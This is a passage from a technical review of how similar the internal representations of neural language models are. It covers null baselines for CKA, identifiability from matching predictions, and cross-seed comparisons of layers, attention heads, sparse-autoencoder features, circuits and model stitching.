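By the same reasoning, the baseline for spanning-tree overlap is 2/n, or 0.002. Adding texts lowers the CKA baseline, but at a width of 4,096, getting it below 0.01 would take more than 400,000 texts.

Width also inflates the score of models that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove this for vectors that combine a shared random signal with separate noise. With a fixed number of texts, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true value. For their setup, the calculation above extends to

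measured CKA ≈ (n × true CKA + d) / (n + d)

If the true CKA is 0.25, the formula gives 0.50 for two models of width 512 and 0.85 for two of width 4,096. Without a correction, the wider models would look much more alike.

Real representations are not pure noise, and their vectors usually vary much more in some directions than in others. The formula for unrelated vectors then becomes D/(n + D), where

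D = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

If all directions have the same variance, D equals the width. But if one of 4,096 directions has as much variance as all the others combined, D is about 4 and the baseline is 0.004. Rottach and colleagues note that effective language-model embeddings often concentrate along a few directions, so the values in the table are closer to a worst case than to what we should expect from real models.

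The effect persists in real networks. Gröger and colleagues compared image models of different widths from two families on the same 1,024 images. The CKA that a pair had to exceed to beat chance rose with the pair's combined width (correlation 0.88).

### How depth raises the score

The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. The more pairs there are, the higher the highest score tends to be by chance alone.

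If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,024 about 3.2. Adjacent layers have similar representations, so their scores are correlated and the real increase is smaller. Gröger and colleagues prove that even without independence, the expected maximum exceeds the average by at most an amount proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of pairs.

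How much this matters depends on how much the scores vary. For nearest-neighbour overlap with 1,024 texts and k = 10, the standard deviation for unrelated models is roughly 0.001, so taking the maximum of 1,024 layer pairs raises the baseline only from about 0.010 to 0.013. The increase is larger with fewer texts, and it can also be larger for CKA if the layers have different baselines, because the maximum then tends to come from the layers with the highest baseline.

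### The null correction

Debiased versions of CKA remove most of the effect of width by leaving out the similarity of each text with itself. Gröger and colleagues propose a more general correction, which works for any measure and also covers the choice of the best layers. It estimates what the whole procedure would report if the models were unrelated:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and record the maximum, T.
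2. Shuffle the rows of the second model's tables, so that each text's vector in the first model is paired with the vector of a random text in the second. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Compute the scores for all pairs of layers again and record the new maximum.
4. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times.
5. Put T and all the shuffled maxima in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold, τ. With 500 shuffles there are 501 values, and the threshold is the 476th.
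6. Rescale the original maximum:

corrected score = max(0, (T − τ) / (1 − τ))

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, while a perfect score remains 1.

Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the relationships between a model's own layers, so the shuffled maxima reflect how strongly those layers resemble one another. The correction also has to come after taking the maximum. When Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, the result still rose with depth.

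The earlier example with a true CKA of 0.25 shows how the rescaling works. For a single pair of layers, the threshold is slightly above the average score of unrelated vectors, so we can use 0.33 and 0.80 as approximations.

| Width | Measured CKA | Threshold | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4,096 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The correction recovers the true value at both widths. In simulations, it also agreed closely with debiased CKA. But a high threshold magnifies errors in the measured score. At a threshold of 0.80, an error of 0.01 becomes an error of 0.05 in the corrected score.

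The correction assumes that the samples are exchangeable, meaning that if the models were unrelated, every way of pairing their rows would be equally likely. This is reasonable for texts chosen independently, but not for 1,000 sentences from 50 articles, because sentences from the same article are alike. The effective number of independent samples is then smaller than 1,000, and unrestricted shuffling can set the threshold too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve these groups, for example by exchanging sentences only within an article or by exchanging whole articles.

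A corrected score above zero is evidence that the two representations are related, but the relationship may be weak or uninteresting. With enough texts, even a tiny similarity exceeds the threshold. The similarity may also come from an obvious property of the texts, such as length. If both models place short texts near one another, shuffling breaks that match too, so length alone could produce a positive score. Shuffling only among texts of similar length would test this explanation.

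When Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through unrelated random networks, the corrected CKA stayed at zero. This is some evidence that sharing inputs does not automatically produce a positive score, but random inputs, unlike real text, have no topics or lengths for both networks to encode.

A positive maximum score shows only that some layer of one model resembles some layer of the other, not that the models are similar throughout. A score of zero does not prove that two models are unrelated, because a weak similarity can stay below the threshold when there are few texts. Corrected scores from different measures can still conflict, because the correction does not change what each measure ignores. For example, corrected CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap give conflicting results on whether larger models become more alike.

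## Whether similar predictions force similar representations

How similar two models' representations appear depends on the measure and its null baseline, so it would be easier to infer their similarity from the models' predictions. If the predictions are exactly equal and the output vectors are varied enough, the models' last layers must represent texts alike. But we can expect real models' predictions to be nearly equal at best, and then their last layers can represent texts very differently.

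### Identical predictions

A language model makes its prediction by comparing vectors. Its last layer computes a final vector f(x) for the text x, and the model also stores an output vector g(y) for every token y. The score of a token is the dot product of the two, so its probability after the softmax is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

The sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a theorem about models of this form. If two of them give every token the same probability after every text, and a condition explained below holds, there is an invertible matrix A such that

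f(x) = A f′(x) for every text x

where f′(x) is the second model's final vector. This property is called linear identifiability. The layers that compute f and f′ can have quite different architectures.

The proof compares each token with a fixed reference token y₀. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

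The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. If the vectors have d coordinates, then d suitable tokens give d linear equations, which is enough to solve for f(x).

Suppose a model has output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) for tokens A, B and C, and after some text it gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The logarithms of A's and B's probabilities divided by C's are 2 and 1, so the final vector must be (2, 1). Another model makes the same predictions with output vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0). The coordinates of its final vector must add up to 2, and the first must exceed the second by 1, so the vector is (1.5, 0.5). Other texts change only the right-hand sides of these equations, so a single matrix converts one model's final vectors into the other's for every text.

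The equations have a unique solution only if the differences between output vectors span all d dimensions. The final vectors must also span the space, or A might not be invertible. These two requirements form the diversity condition. If all the output vectors in the example lay on one line, the part of f(x) perpendicular to that line would not affect any prediction, so two models with identical predictions could differ in that part by any amount.

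The condition requires at least d + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and the final vectors in its smallest version have 768 coordinates, so it easily has enough. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a simple way to check the output vectors. Adding the same vector to all of them changes no probability, so we can subtract their average and test whether the resulting matrix has rank d.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) showed in *All or None* that without the diversity condition, the relationship between the models is weaker but also covers models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions. They used this result to study linear patterns, such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, either all models with the same output distribution have such a pattern or none do.

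Models with identical predictions can still have representations that differ on some similarity measures, because the matrix A can stretch the space. The theorem therefore guarantees a perfect score on CCA, but not on CKA or nearest-neighbour overlap, as with the three rectangles in the earlier example.

The theorem also concerns only whether two models match each other, not whether either has recovered the real factors behind the text. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) addresses the latter question.

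### Nearly identical predictions

Two training runs never produce exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models can be as small as we like while their final vectors are far from linearly related.

Their construction can be pictured in two dimensions. The output vectors of four tokens, A, B, C and D, point east, north, west and south respectively, and each has length ρ. The texts form four equally common groups, one for each token. Each text's final vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as the output vector of the token that should come next.

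The second model is the same except that C and D have swapped places, along with their groups of texts. Each text still points straight at the right token, but no linear map turns the first arrangement into the second. A linear map that keeps A in the east must keep the opposite point in the west, and the texts for C have moved from the west to the south. The two canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and average 0.5.

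The predictions nevertheless become almost identical as ρ grows. The correct token has a score of ρ, the two tokens at right angles to it have scores of 0, and the opposite token has a score of −ρ. At ρ = 2, the correct token has a probability of 0.78 and the KL divergence between the models is 0.18 nats. At ρ = 10, the probability is 0.9999 and the divergence is about 0.0005 nats. The final vectors are unchanged, since only the output vectors grew. The models still give the lowest probability to different wrong tokens, but all the wrong tokens now have probabilities close to zero.

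Nielsen and colleagues calculated the same effect for a pair of models with output vectors spaced evenly around a circle and a more thorough rearrangement:

| Length of the output vectors, ρ | KL divergence (nats) | Average canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Their formal proof shows that there may be no continuous map, let alone a linear one, from the first model's vectors to the second's. The proof rules out such a map by placing two sequences of texts so that they approach the same point in the first model but different points in the second.

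This can happen even when both models have a low loss. If only one token can follow each text, both losses approach zero as ρ grows, so two nearly perfect models can have final vectors that no linear map brings close together.

### Distances that do limit the difference

The KL divergence allows such large differences because it weights each token by its probability. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another makes it 22,000 times less likely, this adds only about 0.00001 nats to the divergence. But the natural logarithm of the probability changes by 10, and the equations that determine the final vector depend on these logarithms, however unlikely the token is.

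Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose the log-likelihood variance distance. For each token y in the first model, let ψ(y) be the standard deviation of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) across texts, and let ψ′(y) be the same quantity for the second model. The main part of the distance is

largest value over y of SD [ log p(y | x) / ψ(y) − log p′(y | x) / ψ′(y) ]

where SD is the standard deviation across texts. The full distance also includes the corresponding term for the reference token and a version that exchanges the roles of texts and tokens, and takes the largest of them all. Two further terms with a very small weight ensure that the distance is zero only if the distributions are equal.

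In plain words, the formula compares how each token's log-probability rises and falls from one text to another in the two models. A token that almost never occurs counts as much as a common one. In the compass example, with A as the reference token, ψ(B) is ρ in both models. Apart from a constant, the log-probabilities of B are as follows:

| Texts that continue with | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
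| First model | 0 | ρ | 0 | −ρ |
| Second model | 0 | ρ | −ρ | 0 |

Dividing by ρ and subtracting gives 0, 0, 1 and −1, which have a standard deviation of 0.71 for any value of ρ. In the pair the researchers constructed, the distance also stays at about 1.32 while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

If this distance is at most ε, then

dissimilarity of the representations ≤ 2dε

The dissimilarity is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1. Nielsen and colleagues calculate it from the scores of d tokens relative to the reference token, which together contain the same information as the final vector. They rescale each score to a variance of 1, pair up the directions in which the two models' scores vary together most strongly, and subtract the average covariance of these pairs from 1. They prove a similar bound for the output vectors.

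The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d). That limit is 0.25 for vectors with two coordinates, but about 0.00065 for the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2. The limit also has to hold for the worst token among nearly the whole vocabulary. Representations seem to stay more similar than the bound guarantees. When the team added noise to a two-dimensional model until the distance reached 0.25, the dissimilarity stayed below 0.1, although the bound allowed values up to 1.

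A follow-up paper uses a simpler distance. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, subtract the average score from each model's scores (also known as logits), add up the squared differences between the models over all tokens, and average the result over texts. If S is this squared logit distance, then

average canonical correlation ≥ 1 − S / (dμ)

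where μ is the variance of the first model's scores in the least variable of the d directions that they span. In the compass example, S is 2ρ², so it rises from 8 to 200 as ρ goes from 2 to 10, even though the KL divergence falls. Since μ is ρ², the formula guarantees only that the average correlation is at least 0, which is consistent with the actual value of 0.5.

The follow-up also shows when a small KL divergence is enough. If neither model ever gives any token a probability below τ, where τ is less than 1/3, then

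S ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

This limit is very weak for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.33 nats per token, roughly the estimate for two Pythia runs with different seeds, would allow S to be almost 8 million. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the dependence on τ cannot be improved by much, so the weakness comes from using KL divergence rather than from a loose proof.

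### What trained networks do

These results show that rearranged solutions are possible, but not that training usually produces them. It might never do so, for instance because similar inputs naturally end up with representations that are close together.

In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues looked for rearrangements in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained the same design with ten random seeds and limited its final vectors to two coordinates so they could plot them. In all ten runs, automobiles were next to trucks and cats were next to dogs, but other neighbours varied. Aeroplanes and birds were adjacent in five runs, and frogs were between them in four others. Trucks were between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another.

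Those last two networks had almost the same loss on new images, 1.19 and 1.18 nats, but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55. Similar performance evidently doesn't guarantee similar final vectors. However, the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.13 nats, nearly as large as the loss, so this pair doesn't show that vectors can be dissimilar when the divergence is small. Their log-likelihood variance distance, about 1.55, was far too large for the bound to be informative.

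The two-dimensional vectors probably exaggerate the problem. Each category on a circle can have only two immediate neighbours, so a network could learn any of several equally good arrangements. With hundreds of dimensions, a cluster of trucks can be close to automobiles, ships and horses at once.

A second experiment varied network width. The inputs were 20,000 random points in a plane, and each point's label depended on its direction from the centre. Each label covered one slice of the circle and the slice opposite, so straight lines could not separate the labels. The team trained networks with three layers of 16 to 256 units, using twenty seeds at each width, and compared only those that classified more than 90% of points correctly. With six labels, between 16 and 20 networks at each width reached that accuracy.

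Wider networks had more similar output distributions, as measured by the log-likelihood variance distance, and more similar representations. Both measures also varied less across pairs of wide networks than across pairs of narrow ones. The final vectors had two coordinates at every width, so the null baseline should not rise with width. The trend held for 4, 6, 10 and 18 labels, though the team left out the narrowest networks in the harder cases because too few were accurate enough.

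Roeder and colleagues had earlier found a similar trend with images. They trained networks to match the top of a photograph to its bottom, and widened the hidden layers from 64 to 8,192 units while keeping the final vectors at 64 coordinates. The canonical correlation between runs rose with network size, the amount of training data, and the length of training. This fits the idea that better-trained networks approach a common solution, but neither experiment shows how similar language models would become.

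In the 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues compared two methods of distillation, which trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". They trained some students to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher and others to match the teacher's scores directly. On an artificial task with seven labels, both kinds of student were 99.9% accurate, but their average canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 with KL training and 0.999 with score matching. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of photographs, accuracy was 48% with KL training and 49% with score matching, while the correlations were 0.52 and 0.77.

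In a further test with pictures of birds, the teacher's final vectors also encoded attributes such as crest colour. A linear classifier could recover these attributes from the students that had matched the scores, although less accurately than from the teacher. With the KL students, it did little better than chance. On the birds and the artificial task, however, the students that matched scores also had a smaller KL divergence from the teacher, so they imitated the teacher better by both measures. CIFAR-100 is therefore the more useful comparison.

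The distillation results are relevant to language models because training on text also minimises a KL divergence, in this case between the source distribution of the text and the model's distribution. Two models trained on the same corpus are in this sense students of the same teacher. Neither minimising this loss nor a small divergence between the two models guarantees that their final vectors match.

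### How far this applies to language models

The compass construction relies on almost certain predictions, but the next token of a text is often uncertain. When two tokens each have a probability of 0.3, a small KL divergence forces the models to have closely matching ratios between the two tokens' probabilities. Uncertain text therefore limits how differently two models can arrange their vectors.

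Similar predictions, as measured by KL divergence, probably do not constrain representations enough to make them similar. A text with 20 plausible next tokens provides only 19 equations that the KL divergence enforces strongly, while the smallest GPT-2's representation of that text has 768 coordinates. The remaining directions depend on tokens that are very unlikely after that text. Nielsen and colleagues similarly note that often only a few next tokens are plausible. But a token that is unlikely after one text is likely after another, and the model uses the same output vector for it in both places. This may make drastic rearrangements of the representations harder to reach in training, but it does not supply the missing equations for each text.

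Few studies have tested this directly on language models. Roeder and colleagues compared the four public sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They applied SVCCA to every pair of models, keeping between 16 and 768 directions. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than any of the three earlier layers they tested. Because they kept the same number of directions at each layer, the null baseline is unlikely to explain the difference. But they averaged the results over all pairs of sizes, so the results do not show whether larger models are more alike.

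In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (2026), Nelson, Fumero and colleagues compared two 160-million-parameter Pythia models trained with different seeds. They converted one model's vectors into the other's and measured the average remaining error as a fraction of the diameter of the set of vectors. Reordering the coordinates and changing their signs left an error of 0.219. Allowing any rotation reduced it to 0.150, and allowing any linear map reduced it to 0.131.

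Nelson and colleagues call this linear match excellent. But the best linear map removed only about 40% of the error that remained after reordering, and the same method left errors of 0.036 and 0.048 for two pairs of image models trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. The test also included only one pair of small language models, so it cannot show whether size has an effect.

The theorem of Roeder and colleagues covers only the last layer, because it depends on the fixed formula that turns the final vector into probabilities. Earlier layers pass through further nonlinear steps, and two networks could reach the same final vectors from different intermediate ones. Nelson and colleagues extend the guarantee to these layers by limiting how much the later steps can distort distances. Suppose that two models have identical outputs, and that their later layers locally stretch or shrink distances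 by a factor of at most 1 + L. Their vectors at the earlier layer then match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most a constant times

√(2L + L²)

If the later layers preserve distances exactly, L is 0 and so is the error. But the guarantee weakens quickly, since the square root is already 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for 10%. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, but note that several common training techniques push networks toward preserving distances.

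There is reason to doubt that language models come close to meeting it. Under the diversity condition, two texts with the same next-token probabilities must have the same final vector. Two letters that both break off after "Yours" might lead to almost identical predictions, with "sincerely" the most likely continuation. An earlier layer may still distinguish the letters by their content. The later layers would then shrink the distance between the letters' representations almost to zero, and L would be very large. For such earlier layers, we can infer little from agreement in predictions, so researchers have to compare the representations themselves.

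## What models trained on the same data share inside

Researchers learn most about how models differ inside by comparing models trained on the same text. They can easily change only the random seed, but models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too.

These comparisons suggest that models trained on the same text represent it in broadly similar ways, but the individual components that process it often differ. Most experiments comparing models trained with different random seeds use models with at most a few hundred million parameters, and there is little evidence that larger models have more in common.

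### Layers

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately.

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, measured how early in training these parts settle. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same deduplicated text. For each part of each layer, they computed the CKA between its output at a given step and at the end of training. After a fifth of training, the average CKA in the largest model was about 0.8 for the MLPs and 0.7 for attention, while in the two smallest models it was around 0.5. At every size, earlier layers settled before later ones.

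This measures how stable representations are within a training run, not how similar they are between models. Two runs could each settle early into quite different representations. The measurement also used ordinary linear CKA, so the larger model's wider vectors could explain part of its higher score, unless the inputs far outnumbered the dimensions.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared the Pythia models, which were also trained on the deduplicated text, directly with one another. They used a debiased version of CKA, treated each token as a separate input, and compared every layer of one model with every layer of another.

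The early layers were very similar across model sizes. In the middle layers, the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters were also substantially alike, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model was unlike all three, so similarity did not rise steadily with size.

Brown and colleagues suggest that early layers are similar because all models must combine word fragments into more useful units. A simpler explanation is that early vectors depend mostly on the token itself. If "the" occurs 40 times in a passage and each model gives it nearly the same vector every time, those 40 positions will have similar vectors within each model, even if the models have nothing else in common.

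The odd result for the 2.8-billion-parameter model may come from its design. Each of its attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer, works with 80 numbers, compared with 256, 128 and 128 in the other three models. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models have the same depth, but because their heads differ in size, comparing them doesn't test width alone. The seed could also be responsible, since there was only one run at each size.

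The 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models differ in their middle layers, even though Kishino and colleagues estimate that the 2.8-billion model is closer to the 6.9-billion one in its predictions than the two smaller models are. If both studies' results hold for the same set of Pythia models, closer predictions did not come with more similar middle layers.

In comparisons between seeds, corresponding layers match. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared two BERT models that differed only in their seed. By CKA, layer 7 of one model was closer to layer 7 of the other than to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own model. But the researchers had to delete almost all the components of a layer's vectors before the result was further from the original, by CKA, than the other model's corresponding layer was. A high CKA score can therefore depend on a few dominant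 directions, so it is weak evidence that two models share finer detail.

Training text seems to affect a model's internal representations more than the seed does. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compared 25 models trained on five corpora, including short stories and code. Average CKA was 0.06 to 0.34 higher between models trained on the same corpus than between models trained on different ones.

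*Logic Before Language* (2026) compares models less directly, using the CKA between every pair of layers within each model. The resulting patterns had a correlation above 0.99 across three seeds, so the layers relate to one another in a similar way in each seed. This doesn't show that the seeds represent texts alike, because in most deep networks neighbouring layers are similar and distant ones are not.

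Differences between models can also be confined to the later layers and not show up on ordinary tests. Brown and colleagues examined 100 BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their training differed only in the starting parameters of the final classifier and the order of the examples. The models scored nearly the same on the standard test, but their accuracy varied widely on a harder test in which counting shared words gives the wrong answer. Brown and colleagues found that the ten best and ten worst models on the harder test had similar early layers but diverged in roughly the last quarter of the network.

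### Attention heads and neurons

An attention head computes, for each token, how much weight to put on that token and each earlier one. These weights refer to positions in the text, so researchers can compare them between models without first matching the coordinates of the models' vectors.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used this to measure how much heads depend on the seed. They trained 26 designs of GPT-style models, with 2 to 12 layers and 7 to 124 million parameters, using 5 seeds for each 12-layer design and 50 for each of the others. Within each design, they kept the data and all other settings the same. For every head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other runs, using the cosine similarity between the two heads' tables of weights, and then averaged these similarities.

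Heads in the middle layers were the least reproducible. In one 8-layer model, average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, so larger models were less reproducible in this respect. The 12-layer models were trained on a different, larger corpus than the rest, but the trend also appeared among the smaller models.

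A similarity of 0.70 can overstate how alike two heads are, because even heads with opposite attention patterns can score well above zero. In a two-token text, the first token can attend only to itself. If the second token attends only to the first token in one head and only to itself in another, the cosine similarity is still 0.5. The first token's guaranteed match matters less in longer texts, which may partly explain why Bali and colleagues found that stability fell as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens.

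Replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, made attention heads in the deeper models substantially more reproducible. The loss on held-out text barely changed. Two training methods that perform about equally well can therefore produce different amounts of internal agreement between models.

Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable across seeds than the heads that feed into it. This is plausible because two heads in one model may together add what a single head adds in another. But they measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, which have different null baselines, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

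Individual neurons match even less often. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues of GPT-2 models that started from different random parameters. Only 1 to 5% of the neurons had counterparts across the models. According to the review, a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so matching individual neurons can miss features that the models share but spread over different neurons.

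### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers call the dictionary's entries features, and many of them respond to something recognisable, such as percentage signs or adverbs like "often".

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the features an autoencoder learns depend heavily on its random seed. This complicates comparing two models by training an autoencoder on each and counting the features that match. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with different seeds, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of the same 160-million-parameter Pythia model, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximize average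 similarity, once by comparing the vectors that detect features and once by comparing the vectors that reconstruct the model's activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features met this standard.

With nine autoencoders instead of two, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the others. Many of these features were not just noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases.

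This method might therefore match fewer than half of the features of two identical language models. A low match rate shows a difference between two models only if it is clearly below the rate for two autoencoders trained on the same model.

The baseline also changes with scale. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the share was 30%. Larger dictionaries had less overlap even on the same model, so some of this drop may come from dictionary size rather than model size. Longer training and an older type of autoencoder both increased the overlap. A comparison that used larger dictionaries for larger models could make those models look less alike only because their autoencoders were less reproducible.

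Later work suggests that the unmatched features matter less than their number implies. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the vectors and predict the next token. The unstable ones individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

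Groups of unstable features often covered the same part of the space in different autoencoders, even though the individual features did not match. For example, one autoencoder might describe a four-dimensional region with the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Another might use (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Both sets cover the region completely, but no vector in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any vector in the other, so no features would count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's test.

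### Circuits

Two models that do the same task may use the same mechanism or different ones. To find out which, researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a set of attention heads and MLPs, and the connections between them, that is enough to carry out the task.

Some circuits seem to recur across models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying, as a universal pattern. Curt Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that Pythia models of different sizes use consistent circuits to work out who receives something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". But the 2024 review describes experiments in which small models trained on modular addition and other algebraic tasks learned different circuits when their starting parameters differed. Language models learn many tasks at once,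 so it is unclear how far results from models trained on a single artificial task apply to them.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show that differences between circuits are hard to interpret even within one model. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task, where the model has to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D is followed later by A B C. They built the sequences from tokens in four frequency bands, plus a control set of tokens sampled according to their frequency. An automated method then removed connections that had little effect on the output until only a small circuit remained. They ran this extraction three times for each set of tokens in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

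Circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, but a circuit found with tokens from one frequency band generally worked on the other bands too. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences between circuits therefore may not mean that the models process rare tokens differently.

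Even repeated extractions from the same band gave different circuits, probably because some connections are redundant. If either of two connections can carry the same information, the method can remove one without affecting the output, but then has to keep the other. Small differences in the test data may determine which one it keeps.

Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers on an artificial task with two rules, one requiring the model to copy from the prompt and the other to answer from memory. The tests correctly found that the models used different mechanisms for the two rules.

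The study compares circuits within each model, so it does not show whether the smallest and largest Pythia models copy text in the same way. But its finding holds at all five sizes, so two models' circuits could have different connections for reasons unrelated to their mechanisms. High measured accuracy can also mislead, because many studies test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of its parts, not only those the method selected. This raised measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

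### Carrying internal states from one model to another

A more practical test is to convert one model's internal states into another's and see whether the converted states still work. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with pairs of models from three families. They fitted a linear map with a constant offset from the smaller model's vectors to the larger one's, and another in the opposite direction. The Pythia models were trained on exactly the same data, but for the Gemma models it is safer to assume only that the data were similar.

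The table gives the loss on web text, in nats per token, when the early layers of one model feed the later layers of the other.

| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

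Chen and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that models of different sizes share features. The combined networks predict text reasonably well, but none does better than the smaller model alone. The maps may understate what the models share, because the team fitted them to reproduce vectors, not to predict text. The results show no clear trend with size. The three pairs are also not directly comparable, because the Gemma maps connect layers about three quarters of the way through the network, while the others connect layers near the middle.

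Mapping a vector to the other model's space and back raised the loss by less than 1% when the vector came from the smaller model, and by 1.4 to 13% when it came from the larger one. This is weaker evidence of similarity, because the vector never passes through the other model's layers, and a wider space can hold a copy of any narrower one regardless of what the wider model has learned.

The maps worked better for transferring classifiers. Across eight datasets, a classifier trained on the internal states of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model was about as accurate on converted states from the 160-million-parameter model as a classifier trained on the larger model's own states. Whole autoencoders converted from the smaller model to the larger one performed better than random but clearly worse than an autoencoder trained from scratch. However, starting training from a converted autoencoder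 reduced the computation needed to reach high accuracy by 30 to 50%.

Chen and colleagues divided the features of GPT-2 small into two groups to see which transferred better to GPT-2 medium. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, still respond when a sentence keeps its form but changes its topic, while semantic features, such as one for food, do not. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. The researchers suggest that a larger model may use its extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings. This would fit Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that models with different seeds disagree more about content words than about function words.

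#### When a close match is not enough

A map between two models' internal states can fit well and still produce vectors that the second model cannot use. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) mapped states from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one. The mapped vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own. Zhang and Xin then inserted the mapped vectors two thirds of the way through the larger model while it answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

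| Vectors in the larger model | Outputs containing the right answer |
|---|---|
| Its own, unchanged | 8.8% |
| Its own, removed and reinserted | 8.8% |
| Its own plus a small amount of the mapped vectors | 9.3% |
| Mapped vectors, rescaled to the usual length | 0.8% |
| Mapped vectors from the wrong questions | 0.6% |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 0% |

Adding a small amount of the mapped vectors made no reliable difference, and replacing the model's own vectors with them ruined its answers. Reinserting the original vectors had no effect, so the procedure itself did not cause the damage.

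A cosine similarity of 0.97 leaves an error about 23% of the vector's length. If all of a model's vectors share a large common component, the differences between texts could be smaller than that error. The results fit this explanation, because vectors from the right questions did only slightly better than vectors from the wrong ones. The gap between 0.8% and 0.6% is less than one question out of 396.

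The failure to improve the answers is less informative. The larger model rarely found the right answer on its own, and a written message from the smaller model didn't help either, so the smaller model may have contained no useful information to transfer. The experiment also covers only one pair of models and one layer.

#### Steering

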